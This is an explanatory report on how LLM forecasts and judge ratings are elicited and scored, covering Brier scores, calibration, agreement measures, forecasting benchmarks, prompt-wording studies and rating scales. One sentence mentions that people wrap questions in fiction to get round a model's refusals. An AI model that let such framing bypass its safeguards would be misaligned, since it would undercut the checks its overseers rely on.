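# Forecasts and ratings from large language models: how elicitation choices shape the numbers, and how to check them

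## What a model's forecast or rating is and how it is scored

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People mostly use them to write prose or code, but some software uses them to produce numbers, such as the probability that a central bank will cut interest rates, a mark out of five for another model's answer, or the chance that a certain attack on a computer network would succeed. The software then averages these numbers, ranks things by them or triggers an action when one passes a threshold, much as it would with thermometer readings.

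Elicitation is everything someone does to get such a number: the wording of the question, the scale, the surrounding dialogue, the output format and the way the software extracts the number. Changing these often changes a language model's answer noticeably, partly because of how the model produces a number.

### From prompt to number

A language model handles text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or short runs of digits. Given an input text, called the prompt, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws one token and adds it to the end of the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next one. An answer like "Probability: 70%" takes several such draws.

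Suppose the model has written "Probability:" and the next token can be 70 with probability 0.5, 75 with probability 0.3 or 80 with probability 0.2. The same model may then answer the same question with 70 on one run and 80 on the next. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable token. At temperature 1, the software draws with the model's own probabilities. At any other temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. As T approaches zero, the software should in principle draw 70 every time.

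The 70 is a stated confidence, the figure the model wrote in its answer. The 0.5 is a token probability, which is the chance that the model writes "70" at that point and not an estimate of whether the event will happen. Averaging the three candidate figures, weighted by their token probabilities, gives 73.5, which no single run in the example would return.

Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, often hidden from the user. The tokens in that reasoning are drawn in the same way, and the final number depends on them, so a chance difference early on can change the answer. The procedures used to produce "the model's number" also vary a good deal. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models rate texts at temperature 1 with the reasoning switched off, and asked for a single score. According to Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat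 Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, the forecasting platform Metaculus runs its own forecasting bots, which search the internet, forecast five times from the same prompt and submit an aggregate of the five forecasts.

### Forecasts, ratings and quantities nobody will observe

A forecast is a probability or quantity for something that people will later be able to observe. For example, ForecastBench, a benchmark described by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, includes the question "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?" If a model gives an event an 80% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been good, because events given that chance should fail to happen about one time in five. Judging a model's forecasts therefore requires comparing many of them with what happened.

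A rating is a score that a model gives an item against a stated criterion, and researchers call a model in this role a judge. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models as judges. Each model compared answers with reference answers and gave 0 for no alignment, 2 for partial alignment or 4 for an exact match. No later event will show whether an answer deserved a 2, so the model's ratings have to be compared with those of other raters. In this study, three expert annotators rated each of the 1,994 answers.

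Human raters also disagree with each other, which limits what comparing a model judge with them can show. A judge cannot be expected to match human ratings more closely than a repeat of those ratings would. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore measures the reliability of a single human reviewer and of the reviewers' average, and compares the judge's agreement with people against that ceiling.

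The hardest forecasts to score are those of unobserved quantities, such as the chance that a criminal group of a given skill would break into a particular power company within a year. If nobody tries, there is no outcome to score against, and a single attempt gives very little evidence about the rate. One can still compare the number with experts' estimates, check whether a set of such numbers is coherent (success within a month cannot be more likely than success within a year), or look at how the same model does on similar questions that do resolve. A model can pass all of these checks and still be badly wrong about the quantity itself. A good record on short-term news questions is evidence of skill at forecasting hypothetical attacks only if there is some argument for why the skill should transfer.

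### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for yes/no forecasts is the Brier score. A forecast f scores (f − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 therefore scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Over many questions, an average of 0 means that every forecast was certain and right, and an average of 1 means that every forecast was certain and wrong. Somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

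Squaring the error may look like an arbitrary choice, but it gives the score a useful property. Suppose an event really has probability p. The expected cost of forecasting f is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

and this is smallest exactly when f = p. Statisticians call such a rule strictly proper: a forecaster does best by reporting the probability they actually hold. The plain distance between forecast and outcome lacks this property. With p = 0.7, an honest 0.7 has an expected distance of 0.42 from the outcome, while a bold 1.0 has an expected distance of only 0.30, so anyone scored on distance should exaggerate. Under the Brier score the same two forecasts cost 0.21 and 0.30, and honesty wins.

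*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* proposes a "Brier Index", which is one minus the square root of the average Brier score, written as a percentage. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50%, and a Brier score of 0.086 becomes roughly 71%, which is easier to explain to a decision-maker. Its authors, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, first described the index as strictly proper, but had to withdraw that claim in March 2026 after two readers objected. On a single question, the index is one minus the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate. This distortion shrinks quickly as questions accumulate, and in their simulation it had nearly gone with ten independent questions. The index ranks forecasters in the same order as the average Brier score, as long as you average the scores before taking the square root.

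The other term in the formula, p(1 − p), depends only on the questions, and no forecaster can reduce it. On fair coin flips, a perfect forecaster averages 0.25. On events that happen one time in twenty, a perfect forecaster averages 0.0475, and so does anyone who always says 5%. A Brier score of 0.10 may therefore be excellent or poor depending on the questions, and scores from different question sets can't be compared directly. ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty. For questions taken from prediction markets, it estimates difficulty from the market's own Brier score. For the rest, it fits a statistical model that separates the difficulty of each question from the skill of each forecaster.

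Calibration is a narrower property than accuracy. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The common summary is the expected calibration error. Forecasts are sorted into bins, and the error is the average gap between each bin's mean forecast and the share of its events that happened, weighted by bin size. If a model makes 60 forecasts of 0.8, of which 42 come true, and 40 forecasts of 0.3, of which 14 come true, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

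A forecaster can have a low calibration error and know almost nothing. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. A forecaster who says 30% every morning has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster says 90% on 20 of the days, when it rains on 18, and 15% on the other 80, when it rains on 12. The second forecaster's calibration error is also zero, but the Brier score is better, at 0.12. Only the second forecaster helps anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Calibration error is also unreliable on small samples. Forecasts of 50% on ten fair coin flips are perfectly calibrated, yet chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.12 between the forecast and the observed share of heads.

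### Why correlation is not agreement

Ratings have no outcome to be scored against, so researchers compare the judge's scores with people's, most often using Pearson's correlation, r. It measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight-line relationship, so it can be high even when the scores themselves differ.

Take five answers that people score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge that gives every one of them a point too much: 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is exactly 1. The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, is a measure of agreement between raters, and its absolute-agreement form also penalises one rater for scoring higher throughout. Li and colleagues give the version for a single rater as

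ICC = (MS_I − MS_E) / (MS_I + (k − 1)MS_E + (k/n)(MS_R − MS_E))

for n items and k raters. MS_I measures how much the items differ from each other, MS_R how much the raters' averages differ, and MS_E whatever variation is left. In the example MS_I is 5, MS_R is 2.5 and MS_E is 0, which gives 5/(5 + 1), or 0.83. A third measure, Cohen's kappa, counts how often two raters choose the same category and corrects for the matches that chance would produce. Judge and humans never once give the same score in this example, so kappa comes out at −0.19, slightly worse than chance.

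So one judge gets 1, 0.83 and −0.19 on the same five answers, and which figure matters depends on what the ratings are for. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports that its three judges scored 0.21 points below three human annotators on average, on a five-point scale. Since the same judges score every model, this offset does not change the ranking of models. (The average absolute error was 0.69, so most of the disagreement varied from item to item, and adding 0.21 to every score would not remove it.) An offset matters more on a German law exam, which has a pass mark. A uniformly strict judge can fail candidates whom people would pass, even if its grades correlate very well with theirs. *BenGER* therefore reports correlation, average error and kappa at the pass mark.

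Han and colleagues measured how often judges correlate well with human ratings but fail a test of agreement. Of their 54 judges, 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human consensus. Of those 36, 27 also agreed with individual annotators about as closely as the annotators agreed with each other, or more closely, while the other nine (a quarter) did not.

One weakness of the ICC is that it depends on how varied the items are. If people score the five answers 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 and the judge again adds one point to each, the error is the same size as before but the ICC drops from 0.83 to 0.56. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares judges with people on 300 samples of model behaviour. For how guarded the models were, r was 0.60 and the ICC was 0.51; for how deferential they were, r was 0.14 and the ICC was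 0.12. The samples were picked to cover a wide range of scores, and the paper warns that this inflates the agreement. Agreement among several judges is also weak evidence that they agree with people. Li and colleagues found that a panel of models and a panel of twelve graduate students were each highly reliable, but the two panels agreed less well with each other than either did internally.

### How accurate the forecasts are now

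Until 2025, the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of the models. Their lead is now too small to detect reliably in the two main public comparisons.

One of them is Metaculus' *FutureEval*, in which developers enter bots in seasonal tournaments and selected professional forecasters, called Pros, answer a subset of the same questions. In spring 2026 that subset had 99 questions. Ten Pros had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots had an hour and a half for each and could not see the Pros' forecasts or comments. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so that luck on the shared questions cannot affect which bots are chosen. It then combines each side's forecasts into one.

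The head-to-head score for a question that resolves Yes is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability divided by the Pro team's. If the Pros gave the event 0.70 and the bots 0.573, the bots score −20. If the bots gave it 0.698, they score about −0.3. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the averages so far:

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Significant lead for the Pros? |
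|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The Pros' lead of 0.26 points in summer 2026 has a p-value of 0.935, so if the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 94% of the time. These figures imply a standard error of about three points, so the teams could be equally good, but the data would also fit a true difference of about six points in either direction. The 20-point gap of a year earlier is well outside that range. Individually, the Pros keep a slight edge, since four of the ten beat every bot. The near-tie also holds only for the best bots, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

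ForecastBench is larger and runs continuously, posing 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset" questions, generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics and Wikipedia, and half are "market" questions from prediction platforms. It compares models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In autumn 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5.

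In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which is behind ForecastBench, announced that the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had probably closed. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy the institute could not distinguish statistically from the superforecasters'. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. The post acknowledges that the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so later comparisons rely on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

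Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected strongly in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise. It also objects that some of the "market" questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are really database look-ups. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but these are fair criticisms of ForecastBench. They apply much less to FutureEval, where the human forecasts are fresh each season and the Pros can confer. Good Judgment also cited Metaculus in its support, because the Pros had been winning there "by a large margin". That was true of the 2025 results but is out of date after the two 2026 seasons.

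The forecaster Robert de Neufville argued in 2025 that models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now thinks they are close, mainly because a model can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. He has been working with a company that builds forecasting bots. From all this, it seems reasonable to conclude that at least the best systems nearly match top human forecasters on questions that resolve within months.

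However, those systems do more than ask one model a question. Cassi's breaks each question into sub-questions, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh the reasoning. ForecastBench's main leaderboard also lets entrants see the current market price, and Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 had mostly repeated it. Its forecasts correlated 0.994 with the prices in its prompt and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. A pseudonymous forum writer, Dominus (2026), later tested the entries against those prices and counted 442 that did worse than the price alone. No entry, including the superforecasters', did reliably better.

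Metaculus ran something closer to a controlled comparison in spring 2026, when it gave 65 of its own bots the same standard prompt but different models. Wilson reports that GPT-5.1 set to reason at length had the highest average score against the other bots in this group, at 11.3. The same model at its standard setting scored 4.6. In the full tournament, the better of the two finished only 18th of 173, behind bots whose makers had mostly built their own systems for searching, prompting and combining. The model clearly matters, and so does what people build around it. These results don't show how much of a given forecast, such as 0.7, comes from the model and how much from the way it was asked.

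## Wording the question and the instructions

A forecasting prompt usually contains a question, which defines the quantity to forecast, and instructions on how to arrive at an answer. The question seems to matter more, at least for good models.

### Fixing the quantity

A usable question names the event, the deadline and the source that will settle it. "Will inflation fall?" leaves the model to guess the country, the price index and the months being compared. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) takes its questions from ForecastBench. One is whether the daily average temperature at the Clermont-Ferrand airport weather station will be higher on 15 December 2024 than on 8 December. Another, about a vaccine for a bacterial infection, begins "According to Wikipedia", so the answer depends on what Wikipedia lists, not on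 the state of medical research.

A model needs today's date to work out how much time is left before a deadline. An event with a 2% chance of happening in any given month has a 21.5% chance of happening within twelve months. The standard prompt that Metaculus gives its own bots therefore includes the date, along with separate fields for the question, the background, the resolution criteria, the fine print and a summary of recent news. It also includes a statement that the criteria "have not yet been satisfied", which is useful because bot makers have repeatedly told Metaculus that their models sometimes mistake an open question for a settled one and submit a near-certain forecast. Units need the same care, since one developer lost 80 points on a single question through a units bug.

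Even professional question writers sometimes write questions that have to be discarded. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 bot tournament, and it dropped one of the 100 questions it had put to its professional forecasters because that question was too ambiguous to resolve clearly.

### The ransom case

Questions about risk often contain a condition, and a badly worded condition can produce a plausible number for the wrong quantity. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated a 2025 study by Barrett and colleagues, in which human experts estimated how much AI would help ransomware gangs. They replaced the humans with two panels of five simulated experts, one run on GPT-5.1 and the other on Claude Opus 4.1. Each panel was a single language model prompted with five different professional backgrounds.

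One of the quantities was the size of the ransom. The briefing sheet gave a payment rate of 30% and an average payment of $550,000 among victims who pay. The question asked for the mean ransom across all successful attacks, which literally means 0.30 × $550,000, or $165,000, because 70% of victims pay nothing. The intended quantity was the amount paid by victims who do pay, and the human experts answered with that. In each simulated panel, however, four of the five experts started from $165,000.

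The distinction matters because the risk model applies the probability of payment separately. If an analyst enters $165,000 as the ransom, the model multiplies by 30% a second time and gives an expected loss of $49,500 per successful attack, less than a third of the correct $165,000.

Lorenz and Fritz then reran the question, stating explicitly that the ransom estimate should assume the victim pays. The table shows the median first-round estimates, in thousands of dollars, for the least and most capable AI assistance in the study.

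| Panel | Wording | Least capable AI | Most capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Original | 180 | 220 |
| GPT-5.1 | Restated | 575 | 700 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Original | 175 | 575 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Restated | 575 | 1,000 |
| Human experts | Original | 550 | 750 |

Under the new wording, all ten simulated experts started within 6% of $550,000. They still differed at the other end, where two of the Opus experts went up to $1.4 million. Those two explained the increase by how much they expect AI to help the attackers, so the remaining disagreement is about AI's effect rather than how to interpret the question.

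The $550,000 was on the sheet both times, so I shouldn't read this as knowledge that the first wording had hidden.

 The models did the arithmetic that the question, as worded, asked for.

The misreading was hard to find. The GPT-5.1 experts included the multiplication in their explanations, but the Opus experts wrote only of "modest increases" in theirs, and the $165,000 appeared only in the reasoning before the answer. The second round made the problem worse, because the only Opus expert with the intended reading lowered its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after a summary showed that one expert was far above the rest. A simple precaution is to have the model write out the quantity it is estimating, with its condition and unit, before it gives the number.

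### Telling the model how to think

Many forecasting prompts contain several instructions such as "think step by step" or "start from the base rate". Schoenegger and colleagues tested such instructions one at a time. Their control prompt asked only for a probability between 0% and 100% in a fixed format, and each of another 37 prompts added or changed one thing. Four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B) answered the same 100 yes/no questions under every prompt, at temperature 0. The researchers subtracted the control's Brier score from each forecast's score on the same question and model, so a negative difference means that the prompt helped.

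They had registered two analyses in advance. One averages the differences and applies a t-test. The other is a mixed-effects model, which accounts for some questions and some models producing larger differences than others under every prompt. The table gives a selection.

| Prompt | What it adds | Simple average | Mixed model | Mean forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | In how many of 100 similar cases would this happen? | −0.019 | −0.014 | 42.7% |
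| Base rate first | Start from the historical frequency, then adjust | −0.016 | −0.011 | 42.8% |
| Chain of thought | Reason step by step | −0.016 | −0.011 | 43.5% |
| Step-back | State a general principle first | −0.015 | −0.011 | 45.5% |
| Superforecaster persona | "You are a highly accurate superforecaster" | −0.006 | −0.001 | 45.3% |
| Overconfidence warning | Be cautious of overconfidence | −0.004 | 0.000 | 45.8% |
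| Scoring rule | Explains the Brier score | +0.002 | +0.006 | 45.3% |
| Bayesian reasoning | State a prior, update it on each piece of information | +0.025 | +0.030 | 47.6% |
| Propose-evaluate-select | Write five answers, assess them, pick the best | +0.028 | +0.033 | 47.0% |

The control's mean forecast was 45.3%. The models' average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, so a gain of 0.015 would be worth having, but it is hard to tell whether the gains are real.

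If none of the 37 prompts had any effect, about two would still pass p < 0.05 by chance (37 × 0.05 = 1.85), one in each direction. Eleven passed in the t-tests, and nine of those were gains. (The paper's text reports eight gains, but its table has a ninth, for a prompt called Deep Breath.) Eleven is well above two, but the comparisons aren't independent, because they all use the same control forecasts. If the control did badly on these questions by chance, every other prompt would look better than it is. On average, 25 of the 37 did at least slightly better than the control, including one that just prints the question twice.

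The researchers used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to account for the number of tests. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank. In the t-tests, the frequency prompt had the second-smallest p-value, 0.0012, which becomes 0.0012 × 37/2 = 0.022 and passes. Base rate first and step-back also passed, each at 0.036, as did the two losses.

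In the mixed model, both losses remained significant but none of the gains did. Such a model is usually preferred because the t-test wrongly treats four language models' answers to one question as four independent pieces of evidence. Here, though, the standard errors for the leading prompts are nearly the same in both analyses, at a little over 0.005. The estimates changed more. Nearly all are about 0.005 less favourable in the mixed model, and the reason isn't clear from the published tables. Base rate first therefore drops from about three standard errors better than the control to about two, which is not enough when any of 37 comparisons could look good by chance.

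The paper also seems to have applied the correction twice in the mixed model. The frequency prompt's z-ratio of −2.563 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.010. This is the third smallest of 37 p-values, so the corrected value is 0.0104 × 37/3 = 0.128, but the table lists 0.128 as the uncorrected value and 0.774 as the corrected one. By the z-ratios, four gains and three losses pass 0.05 before correction, while the paper reports only two losses. A single correction still removes all four gains, so the paper's conclusion holds, though less strongly than its reported p-values imply.

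There is another reason for caution about the gains. The frequency and base-rate prompts also produced the two lowest mean forecasts of all 38 prompts. Lowering every forecast by an amount δ changes the Brier score by

δ² − 2δ(f̄ − ō)

where f̄ is the mean forecast and ō is the share of events that happened. Suppose that a third of the events happened, as with Metaculus's binary questions in spring 2026. Taking 2.5 percentage points off every control forecast would then improve the score by 0.0055, which is between a third and a half of what the base-rate prompt gained. No better judgement of any particular question is needed for that. (Step-back gained almost as much without lowering the mean, so this cannot account for everything.)

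The drops in accuracy are easier to believe. Under the Bayesian prompt, the average forecast was 19.9 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13.4 under the control, so forecasts became more extreme even though the models had no additional information. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating the form of Bayesian updating without doing it properly. The propose-evaluate-select prompt also made forecasts more extreme. It has the model choose one of five candidate forecasts, whereas averaging them might have cancelled some of the error.

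Warning the models about overconfidence left their forecasts almost the same distance from 50%, at 13.7 points. Explaining the Brier score did not help, even though the score rewards honest probabilities. When a prompt allowed the models to decline any question they could not forecast, they declined roughly 160 of 400, and their forecasts on the rest were no more accurate than the control's.

### Longer prompts

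Real forecasting prompts combine several such ideas, so a second study tested 18 longer prompts on the same questions, using the same four models plus two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Some of these prompts combined the better ones from the first study. Others came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt writers or from earlier forecasting papers.

None of the 18 prompts was significantly better than the control in either analysis after correction. The best, which combined all the successful ideas from research on human forecasters, gained 0.009 in the mixed model, with a standard error of over 0.005. Combining the frequency and base-rate prompts lowered the mean forecast to 38.4% but gained only 0.004, less than the sum of their separate gains. The one clear effect was a loss of 0.023 from a prompt written by superforecasters, though this was not significant in the corrected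 t-tests. That prompt tells the model to turn the question into a statement, give odds, think of two or three related events, revise the odds in light of each, and give a final figure.

These findings come from 2024 models that were given a question but no news. Their Brier scores were not far below 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%, and instructions can't give a model information about recent events. Instructions might matter more for a newer model with a good news summary, because it has more information to reason about. But such a model may already do what the instructions ask without being told.

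### Letting software search for the prompt

Metaculus has used automated search to look for better prompts, with news included. In June 2025 Wilson described a program that starts from the standard Metaculus prompt and has Gemini 2.5 Pro draft 25 alternatives. The program scores them on 112 questions, has Gemini alter and combine the five best, and repeats until it has tried 100 prompts. It then tests the best few on 230 new questions.

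Waiting for those questions to resolve would have taken months, so Wilson scored each forecast p against the Metaculus crowd's forecast c:

100 × [c(log₂ p + 1) + (1 − c)(log₂(1 − p) + 1)]

A forecast of 50% always scores 0, and the score is highest when the forecast p equals the crowd's probability c. If the crowd says 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 11.9 and a forecast of 90% scores −10.3. Copying the crowd on the fresh questions would have scored 38.8.

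| Model | Standard prompt | Better of two optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.35 | 11.72 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.02 | 21.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.30 | 18.11 |

Only the gain for GPT-4.1-nano, the weakest model, was statistically significant. The prompts found for GPT-4.1 also helped two other OpenAI models but did worse than the standard prompt on Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Wilson found it easy to make prompts worse, and those prompts also did badly on the fresh questions, but finding better prompts was much harder.

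The GPT-4.1 prompt did worse than the standard prompt in its first live test, the autumn 2025 tournament. It averaged 2.76 points a question over about 350 questions, while the standard prompt averaged 4.71. Metaculus suggests several possible reasons, including that the crowd forecasts used in the search were out of date and that the search ran each prompt once, while the live bots combine several runs. A prompt that brings a model's forecasts closer to the crowd's does not necessarily make them more accurate. The same prompt did better in spring 2026, when one of Metaculus's own bots used it with GPT-4.1 and came seventh among the 65. The bot averaged 6.84, slightly ahead of GPT-5.2 at its standard setting with the standard prompt, but the confidence interval runs from 3.10 to 10.57, so the rank means little.

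Forecasts also did not improve when Kacholia, in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve*, had nine models review their own forecasting record and revise their prompting strategies.

Bayesian prompts have repeatedly done badly. Prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles underperformed in both of Metaculus's searches, and Wilson ran the first search before seeing the Schoenegger paper. The samples are small, but the results agree with the strongest result from 2024.

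The evidence for using base rates is more mixed. Among the prize-winners who answered Metaculus's autumn 2025 survey of bot makers, those who reported calculating base rates rigorously tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.38. In the spring 2026 survey, which covered 41 bots, the correlation was 0.02. With so few bots, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.3 and 0.3. The spring survey tested 33 features, including self-critique (−0.07) and scenario analysis (−0.10), and none was significant after correction for multiple testing. The surveys also rely on self-reports, and a bot that computes a base rate from data does more than one whose prompt only mentions base rates.

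In early 2025, prompting sometimes mattered a great deal. Metaculus reported that a hobbyist's bot running only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini came eighth, while Metaculus's own template bot on GPT-4o came 44th, second to last. But the hobbyist could also change the software around the model, so prompting may not explain the whole gap, and the same template won that season when it ran on a better model, o1. For someone starting now, it seems sensible to use a plain prompt like Metaculus's, which asks for the time left, the status quo and a route to each outcome, and to put the remaining effort into the question and the research.

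### Wording a rubric

For ratings, the rubric does the work that the resolution criteria do for forecasts. It tells the judge what each score means. A rubric can go into the prompt whole, or software can rewrite it or divide it up first, and Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of doing this for the research organisation RAND:

- The single rubric puts the task, the scale and a description of each score into one prompt.
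- Metaprompting has a model rewrite the rubric first, with a role for the judge, more concrete rules and examples.
- The list of items asks about one required element at a time, scores it 0 or 1 and adds up the results.
- Criteria decomposition has a model break the rubric into a tree of smaller criteria, and then fits a weight to each.
- Prompt optimisation uses a program called DSPy to search for the instructions that give the smallest error.

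They tried these with five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on school essays, harmful requests to chatbots, written biology answers and records of AI agents trying to order DNA. Experts had already scored all the material. The measure was the average distance between the models' scores and the experts' scores, adjusted for the length of the scale.

The single rubric did best overall. Metaprompting and DSPy often added noise or overfitted the practice data, and criteria decomposition was consistently worse than the simpler methods. The list of items may help small models, or tasks with many required elements, but it had no consistent advantage.

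The report's headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, mostly reflects differences between models. It compares the single rubric with baseline judges that also used a single rubric but ran on other models, such as the open-source Prometheus and the small GPT-4.1 nano. The ranking of the five methods is better evidence about wording.

The more detailed rubrics may have done worse on the essays because the human graders gave one overall score from one holistic rubric, and a weighted sum of sub-scores measures something slightly different, however carefully the judge assigns each part. Both DSPy and the fitted weights also relied on artificial examples, which one model wrote and another graded. As with Metaculus's use of crowd forecasts, the software was optimising for a substitute, in this case for human scores, and success on it did not fully carry over. The RAND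 team left out reasoning models, partly because of their cost, so the ranking may not hold for the judges people use today. The ranking is still a good reason to try the experts' own rubric first and to use a more elaborate one only if it agrees better with expert scores.

### Different words for the same question

People often respond differently to a treatment with a 90% survival rate than to one with a 10% death rate, although the two are equivalent. A model's forecast should not depend on which of two equivalent wordings is used, but even smaller differences in wording can change it.

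One prompt in the 2024 experiment made the same request as the control but organized it under headings. On average, this barely changed accuracy (−0.005 in the simple comparison and zero in the mixed model). However, the individual differences in Brier score had a standard deviation of 0.10. For a forecast near 50%, a change of that size corresponds to moving the forecast by roughly ten percentage points. Some of this spread may be variation between runs, since the researchers asked each question only once per prompt and a temperature of 0 does not always remove such variation. Still, individual forecasts can move even when the average effect is zero, which matters to somebody who needs one probability for one decision.

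Putting the question inside a story seems to make forecasts worse. People sometimes use fiction to get round a model's refusals, for example by asking for a scene in which a character makes the prediction. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) gave models the same news articles with both kinds of prompt and found that they forecast worse in the story than when asked directly. Wording can also affect whether a model refuses. Wilson noticed that DeepSeek-R1 refused a China-related question under some prompts and answered it under others.

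Whether a forecast is framed as a gain or a loss often depends on which outcome the question names. The answers to "Will the company keep its licence?" and "Will the company lose its licence?" should sum to 100% if both questions use the same deadline and criteria. Suppose the true probability of keeping it is p, and the model adds a bias b to whichever outcome the question names. Its answers are then p + b and (1 − p) + b, which sum to 1 + 2b, so asking both ways reveals the bias. If the model gives 62% for keeping and 46% for losing, the sum is 108%, the bias is 4 points, and the corrected probability of keeping the licence is 58%. This correction works only if the bias is the same in both directions. A model that answers a negated question as if the "not" were absent makes a different kind of error, which this correction will not fix.

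The results for the superforecasters' odds prompt may reflect such a bias. The prompt turns each question into a statement that the event has happened, and its mean forecast was 50%, while the models' averages over all the prompts in that study were between 41.5% and 44.8%. The prompt also changed several other things, so this is only weak evidence.

Averaging the answers to the two versions rarely improves accuracy by much. If the implied probabilities differ by d, the Brier score of their average is exactly (d/2)² lower than the mean of their separate scores. In the licence example the versions imply 62% and 54%, so the gain is 0.0016. A gain of 0.01 would require a difference of 20 percentage points. Asking the second version is more useful for checking whether the model's answer depends on the phrasing.

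The direction of the question also affects how to test a prompt. Two thirds of Metaculus's binary questions in spring 2026 resolved No, so a prompt that makes a model answer No more readily will tend to score well on them. If the same questions were rewritten so that Yes meant nothing changes, that prompt would lower the model's score. Metaculus's standard prompt avoids this problem by telling the model to put extra weight on the status quo, which is the same outcome however the question is worded.

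## Choosing the rating or confidence scale

After fixing the question, the prompt writer has to choose the scale's end points, step size and labels, and decide whether the model scores each item alone or compares it with others. Two experiments from 2026 each changed the numbers on the scale while keeping the task the same. The 0–5 scale performed best in one and worst in the other.

### Three scales, six judges and twelve people

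Li and colleagues had their six models and twelve graduate students score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The students used each scale in a separate session, roughly a week or more apart, and saw the items in a new random order each time. Both models and students could give fractional scores, such as 3.7 on the 0–5 scale. The table shows the ICC (absolute agreement) between the students' average score and the models' average score.

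| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Open-ended answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

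Li and colleagues recommend 0–5, which led on four of the six benchmarks, but its overall lead over 0–100 is only 0.013. They report no confidence intervals. By a standard approximation, an ICC of 0.853 on 150 items has a 95% interval of about 0.80 to 0.89, which includes the results for both other scales. Comparisons between scales are more precise than this interval suggests, because each scale was tested on the same items, but measuring the difference would require the item-level scores. The ICC of 0.570 for MT-Bench on 0–10 is based on only 25 items and has an interval of about 0.24 to 0.78, so it does not justify using a different scale for open-ended answers.

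All six models agreed with the students better on 0–5 than on 0–10, and so did Llama and Gemini at each of four temperatures. But every comparison uses the same student scores, so one odd set of 0–10 sessions would affect them all. The six men in the panel were less consistent with each other on 0–10 (0.836, compared with about 0.90 on the other two scales), while the six women were about equally consistent on all three. The models were, if anything, slightly more consistent with each other on 0–10. The weaker agreement on 0–10 may therefore have more to do with the six men than with the models.

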